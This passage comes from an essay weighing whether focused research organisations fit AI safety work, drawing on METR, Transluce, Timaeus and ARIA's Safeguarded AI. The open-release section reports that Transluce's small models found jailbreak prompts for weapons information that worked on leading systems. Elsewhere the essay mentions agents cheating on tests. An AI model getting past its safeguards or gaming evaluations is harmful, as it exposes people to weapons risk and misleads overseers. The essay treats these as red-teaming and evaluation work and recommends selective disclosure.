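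An older essay by a founder of the evaluation group Apollo Research, *There should be more AI safety orgs*, argued for funding new groups even if many fail. It estimated that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as jobs for them. It suggested giving teams of up to five people $100,000–300,000 per person for a year, or at most $1.5 million per team. It singled out Hoogland's work on singular learning theory as worth more than $500,000 for a year. Critics replied that the field lacked research plans and experienced mentors, not organisations. The essay answered that people learn to lead research by doing it, and can begin by extending other people's work.

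An FRO answers the critics differently, because its founders need one good plan and the engineers they hire don't each need a research agenda. This would suit people from technology companies who build software well but have never led a research project, though it would not help someone who has a promising theory and needs a few colleagues to discuss it with.

### Can anyone say what to build?

Many safety researchers doubt that their main problem is one of engineering. Open Philanthropy wrote that making methods reliable for AI far beyond human ability seems to need fundamental research, which often takes years or decades to produce anything useful. By Kalil's test, that calls for many small bets instead of an FRO. Timaeus fits this description well. Its work is close to one of the 21 areas in the 2025 call, theory about how a model's internal structure develops during training. A sensible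 milestone for 2030 would be impossible to set, because the theory might need a new idea and nobody can predict when, or if, someone will have it.

But researchers who disagree about their field's biggest question can still need the same tools. Docent is useful both to people who think AI will probably be safe and to people who think it will probably be disastrous, because both want to know whether an agent cheated on a test. An FRO in AI safety should therefore promise to build a tool rather than to make AI safe.

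The weakness of this reply is that the work that is easiest to specify may not be the work that matters most. Transluce says its most likely failure is building good tools that many people use but that do not fundamentally change how well people understand AI. Donors can reduce this risk by asking which decision the product would change. For example, a better measure of deception might lead a company to delay a release. If nobody can name such a decision, the project is probably good engineering that isn't needed for AI safety.

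### Planning five years ahead

Anyone planning a five-year project has to consider how quickly AI improves, because a project to build something that today's AI cannot build may become pointless before it finishes. At METR's rate of one doubling every 196 days, time horizons would grow more than 600-fold in five years.

This happened to part of Safeguarded AI, ARIA's research programme on mathematical guarantees for AI systems, which had a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme had one strand for building tools and planned a second in which a dedicated team would develop specialised AI to use them. In November 2025 ARIA called off the selection of that team, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David "davidad" Dalrymple explained that the latest four or five leading models had all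 exceeded his expectations. He now expected ordinary commercial models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway, and thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen no team. His evidence included METR's time horizons, which have therefore already affected a large funding decision.

ARIA expanded the tool-building strand instead. The strand was originally meant for systems that control physical equipment, and now covers software, hardware and groups of interacting AI agents. Dalrymple's first idea for showing that it works is a formally verified firewall for the internet connections used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Like Lean, such tools become more useful as AI improves. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology toolkit, a job that would have taken engineers an estimated 2 to 17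 weeks.

This episode is a reason to ask whether a much better AI model would make a proposed FRO's product unnecessary or more useful. A better model would make specialised AI unnecessary, but proof checkers, shared datasets and devices for verifying what a chip did would mostly become more useful. That usefulness can still be a concern. ARIA will release its toolkit openly and expects AI companies to train on it, so the toolkit may improve AI's capabilities as well as its safety, much as Lean has.

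ARIA could stop early because it had not yet awarded the money. An FRO that has hired 20 people for a job finds it harder to decide that the job is unnecessary. But an FRO employs its engineers directly, so it can move them to a new task within days, while a funder with contracts at several universities has to renegotiate each one. An AI safety FRO would need go/no-go points about every six months, and founders who would use them.

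### Pay and computing

AI safety non-profits compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. An early METR job advert, from around 2023, offered $158,000–276,000 a year. In 2026, METR advertised for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* at $286,000–503,000, about 80% more. Thirty people at the middle of that range would cost almost $12 million a year in pay alone, well above METR's entire spending in 2024.

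METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI labs, and Transluce reports that it regularly competes with them for staff and wins. Neither can offer shares in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so their recruits must care about the work or their independence. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, has said that a shortage of excellent new staff is the main limit on its work, and that fundraising is part of the reason. More money would therefore help METR, at least.

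A fixed five-year budget is risky when pay rises this fast. If the cost of a person-year rose by 80%, to $540,000, the $30 million FRO in the earlier example could employ 11 people instead of 20. Donors could hold back a reserve for pay or fund a shorter project with fewer people.

Testing a model costs far less than training one, so computing is less of an obstacle than it looks. METR relies on free access from the companies it assesses, which saves it a lot of money but gives them a way to pressure it. An FRO of the usual size couldn't afford to train a model near the frontier, but it could study smaller open models, as long as its product also works on the large ones.

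### Access, and the price of independence

Outsiders can now see much more than they could a year or two ago, but only on terms that companies accept. Those terms can change quickly, as Anthropic's did for METR. In September 2026, METR (2026) published an unpaid evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. It had used the model for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could also edit the text. In October, Anthropic could veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), but it removed nothing.

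The same month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access like that of employees. Six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Sizov's report for InternetUA (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto but can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models work. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

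The first large result came on 5 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the main finding, that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR on much of the reasoning behind its conclusion.

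Before this arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, some of whom work in the same building. Gyges is right that METR lacks such authority. The bank supervisors Anthropic offers as a comparison get theirs from the law.

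Even so, METR has published conclusions that Anthropic had little reason to welcome. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If a paid contractor had written the same review, readers would have had to wonder what it had left out to keep the contract. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no longer accepts gifts from staff at the leading ones. This makes hiring harder, but it seems worthwhile for an organisation whose judgements are only useful if people believe them.

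Independence matters less for a tool that anyone can inspect. If a company paid for a feature in Docent, other users could read the code and test the result. Transluce's revenue becomes a concern only when Transluce also evaluates its customers' models, so it should keep tool development separate from evaluations or publish who pays for what.

Full funding in advance would protect an FRO's budget if its work angered an AI company, which is an advantage over annual fundraising. But the funding would not secure access to the companies. METR's staff have worked with AI companies since 2022, and a new team might spend half its term negotiating for access that it would lose when it closed. An FRO would do better to build tools for METR and government evaluators to use inside the companies.

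### Open release and misuse

FROs normally publish what they make, but some safety tools could help attackers. Transluce trained small models to find prompts that get past the safeguards of larger ones. The small models produced prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and these worked on every leading system Transluce tested. Developers need to know about such weaknesses, but the same prompts could help someone get instructions for a weapon.

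The Apollo founder's essay recommends consulting trusted outsiders and then publishing selectively. For Transluce, this could mean telling developers first, publishing the method after they have fixed the problem, and never releasing the most effective prompts. Selective release works less well when a developer has already released a model for download, because nobody can recall the copies.

Evaluators have a different reason for secrecy. If METR published all its tasks, companies could train their models on them, even by accident, and high scores would then be weak evidence of ability. A safety FRO could publish its methods, software and some sample tasks but share the rest only with approved evaluators, as UK Biobank shares health data only with approved researchers.

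### When AI does the research

AI has become good at much of the work that FROs hire people to do. METR found that agents inside the leading companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if the results were easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement. In June, METR thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably carry out frontier research projects of several weeks entirely by itself. On one open-ended task, it used poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information.

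If three engineers with AI can build what used to take 15, an existing non-profit could hire those three. As with the Great Refactor, this undermines the case for a large engineering team, though it matters less for a small group of theorists.

Even with AI, somebody still has to pay people to attempt long tasks, persuade companies to share data, decide what a measurement should mean and support users. AI systems also should not be the only judges of tools meant to catch misbehaving AI. So AI probably makes safety FROs smaller rather than unnecessary. A team of six to eight with a large computing budget might cost $10 million over three years, which more funders could afford than the usual $30 million.

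### Which safety work suits an FRO

| Work | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Long test tasks with measured human times | Good | The product is clear, and making it takes more money and organisation than one lab has |
| A shared dataset of real incidents involving AI agents | Good, if companies contribute | Everyone benefits, but no company wants to go first |
| Tools for searching agents' records | Moderate | Transluce already makes one and may be able to support it from revenue |
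| Tools that verify software or the use of chips | Good once there are users | Better AI makes them more useful |
| A mathematical theory of learning | Poor | Progress depends on ideas that nobody can schedule |
| Reviews of AI companies' safety claims | Poor | The work never ends, and trust takes years to build |

METR's shortage of long tasks is the clearest gap an FRO could fill. Suppose an FRO made 200 tasks that each take an expert about 160 hours, or four working weeks, and paid three experts to attempt each one. At $100 an hour, the experts would cost $9.6 million. A staff of ten for three years, at $400,000 each per year, would add $12 million. The total of $21.6 million is just inside Convergent's usual range. METR, companies and governments could all use the result.

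However, tasks ten times longer than METR's present limit would not stay useful for long. If time horizons doubled every 196 days, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would reach 160 hours in about 21 months, and some of the tasks would be out of date before the experts had finished them. The FRO would have to release tasks in batches and stop if the best agents were already completing most of each new batch. By then, measuring AI by the time a person needs for the same task may no longer be practical.

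Long grants with few conditions would suit Timaeus better, since it might need to abandon its main idea without shutting down. A later FRO could still grow out of its work. If somebody showed that changes in λ are a reliable warning of dangerous behaviour in a medium-sized model, making the method fast enough for the largest models would be an engineering project with a clear end point.
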